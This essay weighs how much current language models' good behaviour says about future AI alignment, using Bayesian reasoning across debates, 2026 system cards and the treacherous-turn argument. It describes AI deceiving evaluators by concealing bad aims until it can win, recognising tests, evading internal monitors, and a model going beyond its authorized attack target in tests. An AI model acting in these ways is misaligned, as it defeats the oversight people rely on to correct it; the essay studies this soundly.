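Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) argues, in effect, for a b close to zero. Ruthenis writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with the broad competence of a human. Some researchers had studied language models, found no sign of secret plotting, and concluded that the catastrophic-risk view was mistaken. Ruthenis accepted their findings but not their conclusion, and argued as follows:

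1. The systems people fear are agents that understand the world and plan to achieve goals in it, as humans do, but with more processing power and alien values.
2. Humans and some human groups are the only known systems of this kind. They deceive and outmanoeuvre each other, the more intelligent ones do it better, and they often fight viciously over small differences in values.
3. A much more capable agent whose values differed slightly from ours would therefore be likely to defeat us.
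4. Language models do not plan in this hidden, deliberate way. They respond to text with something more like learned reflexes.
5. Language models are therefore outside the feared class, and their safety is hardly any evidence about the systems inside it.

Ruthenis compares studying language models to studying gorilla brains in the hope of winning philosophical debates with humans.

Both sides can agree that these three claims cannot all be true: language models are general AIs, general AIs plot in secret, and language models do not plot. Logic alone doesn't show which one is false. The optimists reject the claim that general AIs plot. Ruthenis rejects the claim that language models are general, and says that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks they can develop into AGI.

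The argument also has to assume that findings about humans transfer to AIs. One commenter pointed out that someone could just as well generalize from the fact that humans tend to care about each other and have not destroyed the world. The commenter also asked what mechanism humans and future AIs share that would produce the dangerous traits. Ruthenis replied that humans are the only relevant example of a powerful general intelligence. That is a good reason to study humans, but it does not make b equal to 1 for them, because humans, unlike language models, were not produced by a training run at a technology company.

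Ruthenis also describes a practical danger. A researcher could correctly conclude that current models are safe, later remove a limitation in their design without noticing that the conclusion depended on it, and go on believing the models are safe. This warning holds for any value of b, because a safety finding depends on properties of the tested system, and developers are paid to change those properties.

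### How much the replies recover

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, agreed in a review of Ruthenis's essay that facts about one system called "AI" need not hold for another. Nobody would expect conclusions about the chess computer Deep Blue to apply to Google's Gemini. But Kosoy thought it unfair to say that existing AI provides no relevant evidence. Fairly simple algorithms now perform well on many different tasks, which suggests they capture some of the human brain's important algorithms. Agency could also emerge in a system that only predicts text, because so much text records the decisions of agents.

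Kosoy takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because the theories that predict catastrophe also predict roughly today's level of alignment. On those theories, the danger arises only when three conditions hold together: the AI has a complex goal, it acts in situations that no simulation reproduces well and where a mistake could be catastrophic, and its task is hard enough that an AI able to do it could also cause a catastrophe. Kosoy wrote that no modern AI system operates under all three.

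Kosoy's argument differs from Ruthenis's, although both lead people to discount the same evidence. Ruthenis lowers b, which weakens every finding about language models, including alarming ones. Kosoy leaves b unchanged and says the likelihoods were already close. If they were 0.80 and 0.75, the ratio would be only 1.07 even with perfect transfer. But this applies only to good behaviour by systems that don't meet all three dangerous conditions, and a system that met them and still behaved well would be much stronger evidence. Kosoy's argument is easier to test, because researchers can check whether alignment gets worse as systems come closer to meeting the three conditions.

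Ryan Greenblatt replied that researchers can get significant data from current models if they design experiments carefully. His example was "model organisms", models researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. He would have accepted the weaker claim that the absence of catastrophic behaviour in ordinary chatbots is not much evidence about more powerful systems. Ruthenis conceded that the title might have been too strong, and that current training provides some data on how training shapes a model. But Ruthenis still held that the computations inside today's models may leave out something essential to general intelligence.

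That concession means b is not the same for all research on language models. An experiment on how training rewards shape a model's habits will still be relevant if developers train later systems with rewards, but a survey of how politely a chatbot answers its users is relevant only if later systems resemble that chatbot.

Greenblatt also described how a powerful AI might lack the hidden planning that Ruthenis thinks essential. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and it might be able to make complicated plans only by writing them out, where people could read them. Greenblatt thought it about 15% likely that AIs able to automate research and development would be unable to plan silently within a single step. In that case, today's work on monitoring a model's written reasoning would transfer well. Ruthenis thought such a system conceivable, but expected it to need so much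 computing power that a different design would reach AGI first. A commenter who defended the essay agreed that people would be in a good position if a model's reasoning reliably showed its plans, but did not think developers were on course to achieve this by default.

Another commenter objected to drawing a sharp line between AGI and other systems, and thought it more useful to ask how much dangerous goal-seeking an AI needs to reach each level of ability. The commenter argued that a system as useful as a language model might have had to be as wilful as a chimpanzee, which does tasks only for treats, but that language models turned out to be far easier to direct than any animal. Ruthenis answered with a story about a tribe that adopts a puppy from an advanced civilization nearby and wrongly infers from its loyalty that the civilization is friendly. The commenter replied that the comparison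 would be fair if language models were only as capable as puppies, but they already do valuable intellectual work.

The commenter judged that this evidence favours, by between 1.5 and 2 to 1, the view that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking. With the likelihoods used above, this corresponds to a b between about 0.33 and 0.56. The commenter also recommended larger updates as systems come closer to AGI, and had already counted some systems as slightly bad news and others as slightly good. Updating along the way seems better than waiting for a system that everyone agrees is general, because by then it may be too late to use the evidence.

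### The discoveries of 2026

Ruthenis's essay also claimed that the limit on what language models can do and the limit on how dangerous they can be are "the same limit." It predicted that developers could make the models 1,000 times larger without risking extinction, but that the models would never do "anything really interesting," such as inventing whole new fields by themselves or making discoveries that revolutionized technology. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) went on to predict that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to "math being solved," and added that if they did, this might invalidate the other predictions.

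Language models then produced a series of major results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem about 80 years old, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). In July Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found new weaknesses in cryptographic methods, at a cost of about $100,000. OpenAI followed with solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each, although Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Kakaes reported in the newsletter *Transformation* that in September 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and for which the Clay Institute had offered a $1 million prize.

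These results refute the claim that language models would do nothing interesting, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower prediction about new fields. Schneier on Security sorts the advances up to August into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's agents and a second team using AI both relied heavily on a strategy from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had broken with the methods most of their colleagues used. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. The same article quotes the opinion that brute force was "highly unlikely" to have found the summer's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so the models may have shown some creativity.

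*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) plotted public data from several fields and found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics, but not dramatically in optimization, the search for more efficient ways of doing a known task. The data end in August and exclude anything AI companies have kept private.

Ruthenis had begun to change position before these results. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI, but gave about a 20% chance that they would lead to transformative technology, runaway progress or human extinction. The 2023 essay had said that language models of any size should be "totally safe" with respect to extinction. If a language model could be lethal without being AGI,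 evidence that it cannot become AGI would not be enough to show that it is safe.

*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, an essay from autumn 2025 that takes a similar view of language models, explains how they could succeed in mathematics without general intelligence. A human mathematician can keep only a few ideas in mind at once and often has to invent a new concept to make progress. A language model can instead recall an obscure theorem that fits, or combine hundreds of known pieces. The essay concludes that language models could more or less automate the proving of precisely stated theorems without becoming AGI. People who already held this view did not have to explain the mathematical results away after the fact, and those results count only slightly against their view.

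Ruthenis returned to the subject in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* after the Navier–Stokes result, calling all of AI's mathematical results so far "conceptually stale", meaning that the models had laboriously assembled them from known pieces by known methods. Ruthenis found it telling that language models had produced a stale result as big as Navier–Stokes before even a small new concept. Ruthenis accepts that current methods can lead to superhuman hacking, perhaps enough to cause a global disaster, and to superhuman but "workmanlike" mathematics. Ruthenis also calls AI a revolutionary technology, possibly on the scale of the industrial revolution, but maintains that there has been almost no new evidence since 2022 that this kind of AI could cause runaway progress.

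That last claim is too strong. In 2025 Ruthenis said that solving mathematics might overturn the other predictions, so a large step towards it should count as some evidence against them. A test of novelty that both sides accepted beforehand would help. A commenter on Ruthenis's post suggested training a model without any material on general relativity, giving it one textbook on the subject, and seeing whether it could then do the work of a competent graduate research assistant.

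Another reply was that an AI might not need new concepts to kill everyone, a possibility Ruthenis had not addressed. Ruthenis answered that extinction would require many AIs to coordinate on a long-term strategy, which they cannot yet do, and that people would first have to put them in charge of a great deal of machinery. These are reasons to think the danger is some years away, whereas in 2023 Ruthenis thought that language models were safe at any size.

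The discoveries also change what the good behaviour of language models implies, even if someone reasons as Ruthenis did. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance to the claim that language models are the general kind of AI and an independent 80% chance to the claim that general AIs plot in secret. If both claims are true, a search for plotting in language models has a 10% chance of finding nothing. Otherwise it has a 90% chance. The search finds nothing, and then the models make discoveries that are nine times as likely if language models are general. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

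| Stage | Language models are general | General AIs plot in secret |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 80% |
| After the search finds no plotting | 22% | 69% |
| After the discoveries as well | 72% | 44% |

Before the discoveries, the good behaviour mainly lowers the chance that language models are general, as Ruthenis inferred. Once the discoveries raise that chance again, the good behaviour becomes much stronger evidence against the claim that general AIs plot. Someone can avoid this conclusion by denying that the discoveries are evidence of generality, as Ruthenis now does. The conclusion also fails if the models that made the discoveries turn out to plot, or to have hidden their plotting from the people who searched for it. But someone who accepts that language models have become general can't dismiss their behaviour as data about a different kind of system.

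### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt that findings about present systems will transfer, and it applies even if future AIs are the same kind of system as today's language models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they call the central difficulty of alignment "the gap between before and after." Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so engineers can test their ideas on it and correct their mistakes. After the gap, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so a solution has to work the first time. A method could pass every test before the gap and still fail after it because the conditions have changed.

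In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the job-automation company Mechanize, ask why anyone should expect a sharp gap. They think AI will pass through many intermediate stages, and they compare it to genetic engineering that made people slightly more intelligent in each generation. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have had many chances to notice problems and adjust. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since it would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released each version, watched for problems and fixed them.

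Yudkowsky and Soares had addressed the possibility of slow progress with an analogy to dragons. If people tried to enslave baby dragons, how slowly they grew would matter little, because the adults would eventually agree among themselves to roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether a slower childhood would make them safer. This is true, but the same objection applies to their own example of enhanced humans, who do not exist either.

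The two sides are partly answering different questions. Intermediate stages give people time, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on the gap being sudden. But time helps only if people can detect the dangerous fault while they can still fix it. If an AI would turn against its makers only when it could win, practice at earlier stages would not reveal that. If the fault appears gradually, as machine failures often do, people would have many chances to catch it. The history from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can correct faults they can see in systems that cannot stop them, but much weaker evidence about faults that appear only when a system can resist correction.

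Suppose that safety findings have a 95% chance of carrying over from one generation of AI to the next. If developers test only the first generation, the chance that their findings still hold is about 60% after ten more generations and 36% after twenty. If they test every generation properly and fix the problems they find, they rely on only one untested step at a time. But at the step to the first AI that they could not correct, there would still be a 5% chance that the findings would not carry over. Intermediate stages can therefore make the leap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe much smaller, but they do not remove it. They do not make it smaller if the tests are misleading or competition leaves developers no time to act on the results.

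Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers some support for each side. It argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, and that this continued after models became too capable for humans alone to supervise. Barnett and colleagues would expect this. But it also argues that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the rising stakes. Developers now use models to monitor other models, which works only because the models have shown little sign of scheming or colluding. If models began to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

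### The same discount for good and bad news

People may reasonably disagree about b, but each person has to use the same b whichever way a finding turns out. Suppose someone hopes for a result that supports their view by 4 to 1. If they get it, they treat it as fully transferable and move from 50% to 80%. If they get the opposite result, they decide that current models are very different from future ones, set b at 0.1, and fall only to 47%. The two results were equally likely, so before the experiment they could expect to end up at 63.5% on average. That average should equal the 50% they started with, so the added confidence comes from how they read the evidence rather than from the evidence itself. With b at 0.1 for both results, they would end up at either 53% or 47%, which averages to 50%.

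Both sides of the argument over the book are open to this criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbot misbehaviour as matching their theory, but say that a chatbot's friendliness is very little evidence about its internal state. Barnett and colleagues cite chatbots' growing obedience as a reason for optimism, but say that strange behaviour in response to hostile prompts shows little about superintelligence. Each side has an argument for its choice. Developers train chatbots to sound friendly, and a superintelligence might rarely meet prompts designed to confuse it. To show that it isn't using its argument just to dismiss unwelcome results, each side would have to say whether it would have dismissed the same kind of test if the result had supported its view.

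Bad news can still rightly change people's minds more than good news. Nobody should drive a truck across a bridge that has collapsed under a bicycle, but a bridge that holds a bicycle may still collapse under a truck. Suppose a bridge strong enough for trucks has a 1% chance of collapsing under a bicycle, and a weaker bridge has a 20% chance. A collapse then favours the view that the bridge is too weak for trucks by 20 to 1, while a safe crossing favours the view that it is strong enough by about 1.24 to 1. The likelihoods already account for this difference, so it does not justify a different b. Anyone who would have treated a collapse as proof of danger has to count a safe crossing as weak evidence of safety.

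## What good behaviour and the absence of disaster show

Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in its training, and developers keep giving it new tools. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that people would catch these systems plotting to kill everyone, and they point out that this rarely, if ever, happens. This extensive record is the skeptics' most familiar evidence.

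Its weight depends on how likely people were to notice plotting if it was there. Call that probability d, and suppose for simplicity that nobody ever raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then has a probability of 1 if AIs do not plot and 1 − d if they do, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "no plotting" is:

1 / (1 − d)

A search with a 90% chance of finding the plot gives a ratio of 10, and a search with a 50% chance gives 2. If nobody looked, d is zero and the ratio is 1. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore true when nobody has looked, but not after a careful search.

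A large number of harmless conversations can be strong evidence against some kinds of plotting AI. Suppose a plotting system gave itself away at random in one conversation out of ten million. The chance of no slip in 100 million conversations would be about 1 in 22,000, so if people would have noticed a slip, the harmless record nearly rules that system out. But a system waiting for a real opportunity would have the same reason to keep quiet in every conversation, so 100 million of them would provide little more evidence than one. In *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply to Barnett and colleagues, S.K. adds that no known model could survive without people or take over the world. A model that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing, so even one with terrible aims might have no reason to try.

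### The record up to 2025

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, checked the classic argument for AI catastrophe against what had happened from 2023 to 2025. The argument, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, is that AI will begin to improve itself at an accelerating rate (an "intelligence explosion"), that this will produce a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence will have lethal aims. El Louadi compared each step with companies' technical reports, investment figures and studies of how performance grows with computing power, and found no instance of any of the three steps.

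According to the paper, attempts at self-improvement produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, human researchers devised every major advance in model design, and performance rose smoothly as developers used more computing power. The paper treats models' familiar faults as ordinary statistical errors and their flattery of users as excessive deference, which one would not expect from a system seeking power. It concludes that sixty years without self-improving or strategically misaligned AI, alongside large present harms, "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

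Updating in that direction is right, but how far depends on when the theory predicted something would happen. If an intelligence explosion had a 2% chance of starting each year since 1965, the probability of sixty years without one would be about 30%, and its absence would favour scepticism by 3.4 to 1. But almost nobody thinks the computers of 1975 could have started one. If only 2023 to 2025 carried that yearly risk, the ratio would be 1.06 to 1. In the AI 2027 scenario, one of the paper's two main targets, superhuman AI does not arrive until about 2027.

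The paper's graphs add less than they seem to. The line for observed progress shows performance that El Louadi calculated from the growth in computing power, not the measured performance of actual models. The formula already assumes a smooth relationship, so the line could not have shown it if AIs had begun to speed up progress by redesigning themselves. The other graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while annual research spending rose to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

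Events in 2026 weakened several of the paper's conclusions. It called current models "narrow", which is hard to maintain after that year's mathematical discoveries. It also stressed that humans direct every stage of AI development, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed one from a recent paper in the journal Science and was 100 times smaller. The claim that progress is smooth looks weaker too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called the model a "meaningful step change" in solving unfamiliar problems and learning efficiently from them.

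The paper also said, without citing a measurement, that rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude every year. After reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low."

El Louadi's central negative finding, that nobody has observed a runaway intelligence explosion or a misaligned superintelligence, has held up better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a developer's report on its new models' abilities and risks, reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. El Louadi had acknowledged that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. Several other things that the paper said had never happened did happen within a year, which is a reason not to put much weight on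 the claims that still hold.

### The treacherous turn

Some people who fear catastrophe think that even a much longer good record would be misleading. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines decades in which self-driving cars have fewer accidents as they get smarter and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment and find that it cooperates more as they make it more intelligent, so they release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". An AI with bad aims would behave well while it was weak, because that would be the best way to get out, and would strike only when nobody could stop it.

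Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good aims if a system with bad aims could conceal them. Suppose a system with good aims behaves well with a probability of 0.99, and a system with bad aims that can conceal them behaves well with a probability of 0.95, since it sometimes slips. The likelihood ratio in favour of good aims is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, so a good result is almost no evidence of good aims. If the system with bad aims is too weak to conceal them and behaves well with a probability of only 0.30, the ratio is about 3.3.

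Good behaviour is therefore most informative about the systems that people fear least. In practice, nobody knows exactly when a model becomes able to conceal its aims. Let c be the probability that a system with bad aims could do so:

P(good behaviour | bad aims) = 0.95c + 0.30(1 − c)

| c | Likelihood ratio for good aims | Belief in good aims, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
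| 0.5 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 51% |

Repeating the test helps, but only up to a point. Suppose c is 0.1, so that someone at 50% initially puts 45% on open bad aims and 5% on concealed ones. After ten good results, treated as independent, the 45% falls almost to zero. The 5% rises to about 6%, because a system that conceals its aims passes nearly as often as a well-meaning one, so concealed bad aims gain some of the probability that open ones lose. The person is right to feel much safer, but nearly all the remaining danger comes from concealed aims, which more tests like these would do little to reveal.

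With the same numbers, however, a single lapse favours concealed bad aims over good ones by 5 to 1, so tests are worth running even on a system that might be hiding its aims.

Bostrom gives an example of an AI that is not deceptive at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy. Initially it can do this only by being helpful and making money, so it does, and it gets better at both as it becomes more capable. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more fully. Before that moment, a search for hidden plans would find none, because the AI would have none. Good behaviour by such a system is therefore no evidence of what it will do once it has more options, even if it is honest when people test it.

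### The colleague with the cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of today's chatbots partly because many different goals could lead an AI to pretend to be nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be trying to poison everybody. Without specific evidence of a plot, they say, the poisoning theory is implausible, and so is the theory that millions of AIs that seem friendly are secretly hostile.

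The theory does need evidence of its own. A likelihood ratio of 1.04 should change people's estimate of the chance of concealment only slightly, and the change should be downward. The fact that an AI hiding something would also behave well does not make good behaviour evidence of hiding.

The cookie example is persuasive, though, because people have worked in offices for a long time and very few of them have poisoned anyone. If the chance that a colleague is a poisoner is one in ten million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.04 leaves it at about one in ten million. The same evidence would lower Greenblatt's 25% estimate for scheming to about 24%. Nobody has a comparable record of what AIs do once they can overpower people, so the estimate has to come from theories about what training produces, and the two sides disagree about those theories.

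Developers adjust AI models that behave badly until they behave better. Models with good aims and models with harmful aims could both end up behaving well under this pressure. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good aims, but the pressure adds no reason to expect harmful ones.

Danaher had made a more general version of the objection in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists defend belief in God against the argument from suffering by saying that humans understand too little to conclude that suffering serves no purpose just because it seems to serve none. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn similarly prevents us from concluding that an AI is safe just because it seems safe. He argues that if an AI can also hide how intelligent it is, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been biding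 its time in 2015, since nobody had been watching for the moment when an AI first learned to deceive.

Danaher says this could lead to two opposite conclusions. One is that an idea with such absurd implications needs to be dropped or revised, so people can go on relying on careful testing. The other is that the idea is correct, so people should be even more afraid than Bostrom is and shut down AI research at once. Danaher does not settle which is right, and says that legitimate worries about AI could survive the criticism.

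Watson's good behaviour was real evidence, because a quiz machine almost certainly could not sustain a long deception. The paralysing doubt arises only if c is close to 1 for every system, which the treacherous turn does not require. But c must rise at some point if AIs keep improving, and we will not be able to tell from good behaviour alone when it has risen.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that hides bad aims only during tests must be able to tell when it is being tested, and recent models often can. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more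 than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a new way of wording them, so the number of such comments is at best a rough measure of evaluation awareness.

Recognising a test is not a sign of bad aims, since an honest employee may also notice that a suspicious email is a security drill. But if the finding raises someone's estimate of c from 0.1 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio from a good test result falls from 2.7 to 1.6. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests show. It also reports that Astra's "monitorability", roughly how easily people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

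OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorized to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

Visible evaluation awareness does not easily explain Astra's result of zero. If Astra had the same tendencies as Sol, recognised the test 41% of the time, and always behaved well when it did, it would still have overstepped in 48% of the other cases, or about 28% of the total. But the 41% comes from different tests, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also modelled this test on a real incident, which might have made it easier to recognise. The drop from 48% to zero is good news, but less so than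 it would be if evaluation awareness were not a concern.

Researchers can check whether a model has recognised a test even if it doesn't say so. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looks for signs of this recognition in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and then studies the effect of suppressing those signs. This is much more informative than running another ordinary test. If the model behaves worse when it no longer recognises the test, its earlier good behaviour was partly a response to being tested. If it behaves just as well, the earlier results count for more.

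Behaviour in real use is also important evidence, because a model cannot treat all of it as a test. OpenAI now runs automated checks for misalignment whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, as it already did inside the company. These checks give some chance of finding problems in records that would otherwise go mostly unexamined. That chance may be well below 100%, since Astra can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks, according to the critical commentary.

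### Only survivors can look back

Skeptics also cite a much longer record of failed predictions that the world would end. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, replies that nobody would be here to notice if one of those predictions had come true.

The idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They consider a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, that has a probability P of happening in some period and that humanity survives with a probability Q. Given that humans exist afterwards, the probability that it happened is:

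PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. Survivors find such eruptions 5.5 times rarer than they are, because most of the worlds that had one have nobody left to count it. As Q approaches zero, the discrepancy grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

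Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. The survivors know how often eruptions occurred and also that they survived, and long survival is more likely if eruptions are rare. Suppose the chance of an eruption before each generation is either 1/2 or 1/11, each eruption has a 9 in 10 chance of killing everyone, and eleven generations have passed with one eruption. If we take survival for granted, the single eruption favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. But eleven generations were about 280 times as likely to survive at the lower rate. Combined, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, so the simple count of one eruption in eleven generations was a good guide to the rate.

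Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety and sees no fatal eruption. The Martian can treat this as evidence that such eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same history has the same evidence, and it should not matter that the Earthling could not have seen a different outcome. Selection can matter in other cases, such as a study of centenarians. If researchers seek out people who have already reached 100, their survival is weak evidence about the effects of their diet. If the researchers chose them at random when they were young and they all reached 100, their survival is strong evidence.

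The argument depends on treating our survival as something we learned, and philosophers disagree about whether we should. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same dispute about the existence of life, which some count as evidence and others assume from the start. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) is closer to Thomas, and says that one person's survival of a calamity would be some evidence that a large share of humanity survived. Thomas's case seems stronger, since people do not usually ignore a fact just because they could not have observed its opposite.

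For AI, however, it matters little who is right, because the record is too short for survival to be strong evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit on the risk from natural causes, deliberately leaving out risks that humans create. Surviving for 200,000 years favours a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. But if AI had carried a 5% risk of extinction in each of the past four years, humanity would still have had an 81% chance of surviving them, so survival favours zero risk by only 1.2 to 1. Even that overstates the evidence, because most people who fear extinction expect the danger to come from more capable systems than those of the past four years.

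Smaller disasters are more useful evidence because people survive to record them. When Q is 1, the formula gives P, so the shadow disappears. If AI had caused a series of accidents that each killed thousands of people, everyone would know, and none has been recorded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that evidence for one form of harm does not by itself establish another. The absence of smaller disasters is evidence against extinction risk only to the extent that they would probably have come first. That is reasonable to expect if AI fails as other machines do, but an AI waiting until it could win would have avoided causing them.

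## The charge that a worldview cannot be falsified

If a dangerous AI would look harmless until it could overpower humans, no amount of good behaviour by AI can refute the view that it poses a catastrophic risk. Critics therefore call this view unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong, and say it falls outside science. The other camps face versions of the same charge, which can refer to several different faults, some much more serious than others.

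### What it takes to refute a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if it rules out something people could observe. He admired Einstein's general theory of relativity because it specified how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and the astronomers who measured this during an eclipse in 1919 could have found a different amount. He contrasted Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler could say that a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that another man who jumped in to save the child needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue.

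Popper argued that Marx had made testable predictions about the coming revolution, but that when they failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He considered unfalsifiable claims unscientific, but not necessarily false or meaningless.

A failed prediction rarely refutes any single claim. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. A theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false but not which one. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers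 in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, because this time Newton's theory was wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how to divide the blame. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the core claim that training does not reliably give advanced AIs the goals their developers intend. The auxiliary assumption, which they treat as independent, is that this problem would already make chatbots hard to control. If both are true, there is a 10% chance that chatbots will turn out to be easy to make friendly. Otherwise there is an 80% chance. Chatbots then do turn out to be easy to make friendly. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

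| Belief in the auxiliary assumption beforehand | Belief in the core claim afterwards |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 20% | 45% |

When a prediction fails, people who never relied much on the auxiliary assumption can keep most of their confidence in the core claim, but people who were nearly sure of the assumption cannot. What people wrote beforehand matters because everyone is tempted to remember having doubted the assumption all along.

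The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it normal for scientists to protect a core theory by changing the assumptions around it. He called a research programme progressive if these changes predicted new facts and some of the predictions proved correct, as with Neptune, and degenerating if each change only accounted for the latest failure. This is a better test for worldviews than a single refutation, but it is slow. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme could recover, so his test does not determine when to give up on one.

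### Explaining what everyone already knows

Many people think a theory earns less credit for explaining an observation after it is known, which is called accommodation, than for predicting it. Bayes' rule does not obviously support this view, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on when anyone worked out what the theory implies.

The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example in 1988 that shows why timing can still matter. Someone watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Nobody would give that prediction more than about a 50% chance. But if someone else had predicted all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 were correct, almost everyone would trust the last prediction. The two lists could be identical, but a person who has seen the results can always match them, whether or not they understand the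 coin. A correct account given afterwards may therefore not be evidence that the person's method works, as a correct prediction is.

Bayes' rule has a further difficulty here, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Physicists counted this as strong support. But if people are already certain of an observation E, then P(E) is 1 and P(E | H) is also 1, so the rule gives:

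P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = P(H)

On this calculation, Mercury's orbit gave Einstein's theory no support. A common answer is to ask how probable the observation would have been to someone who had not heard of it. Another is that the new evidence in 1915 was Einstein's discovery that his theory implied the known orbit. His theory also had no part he could adjust to fit Mercury, so he had much less freedom than the person reciting coin tosses.

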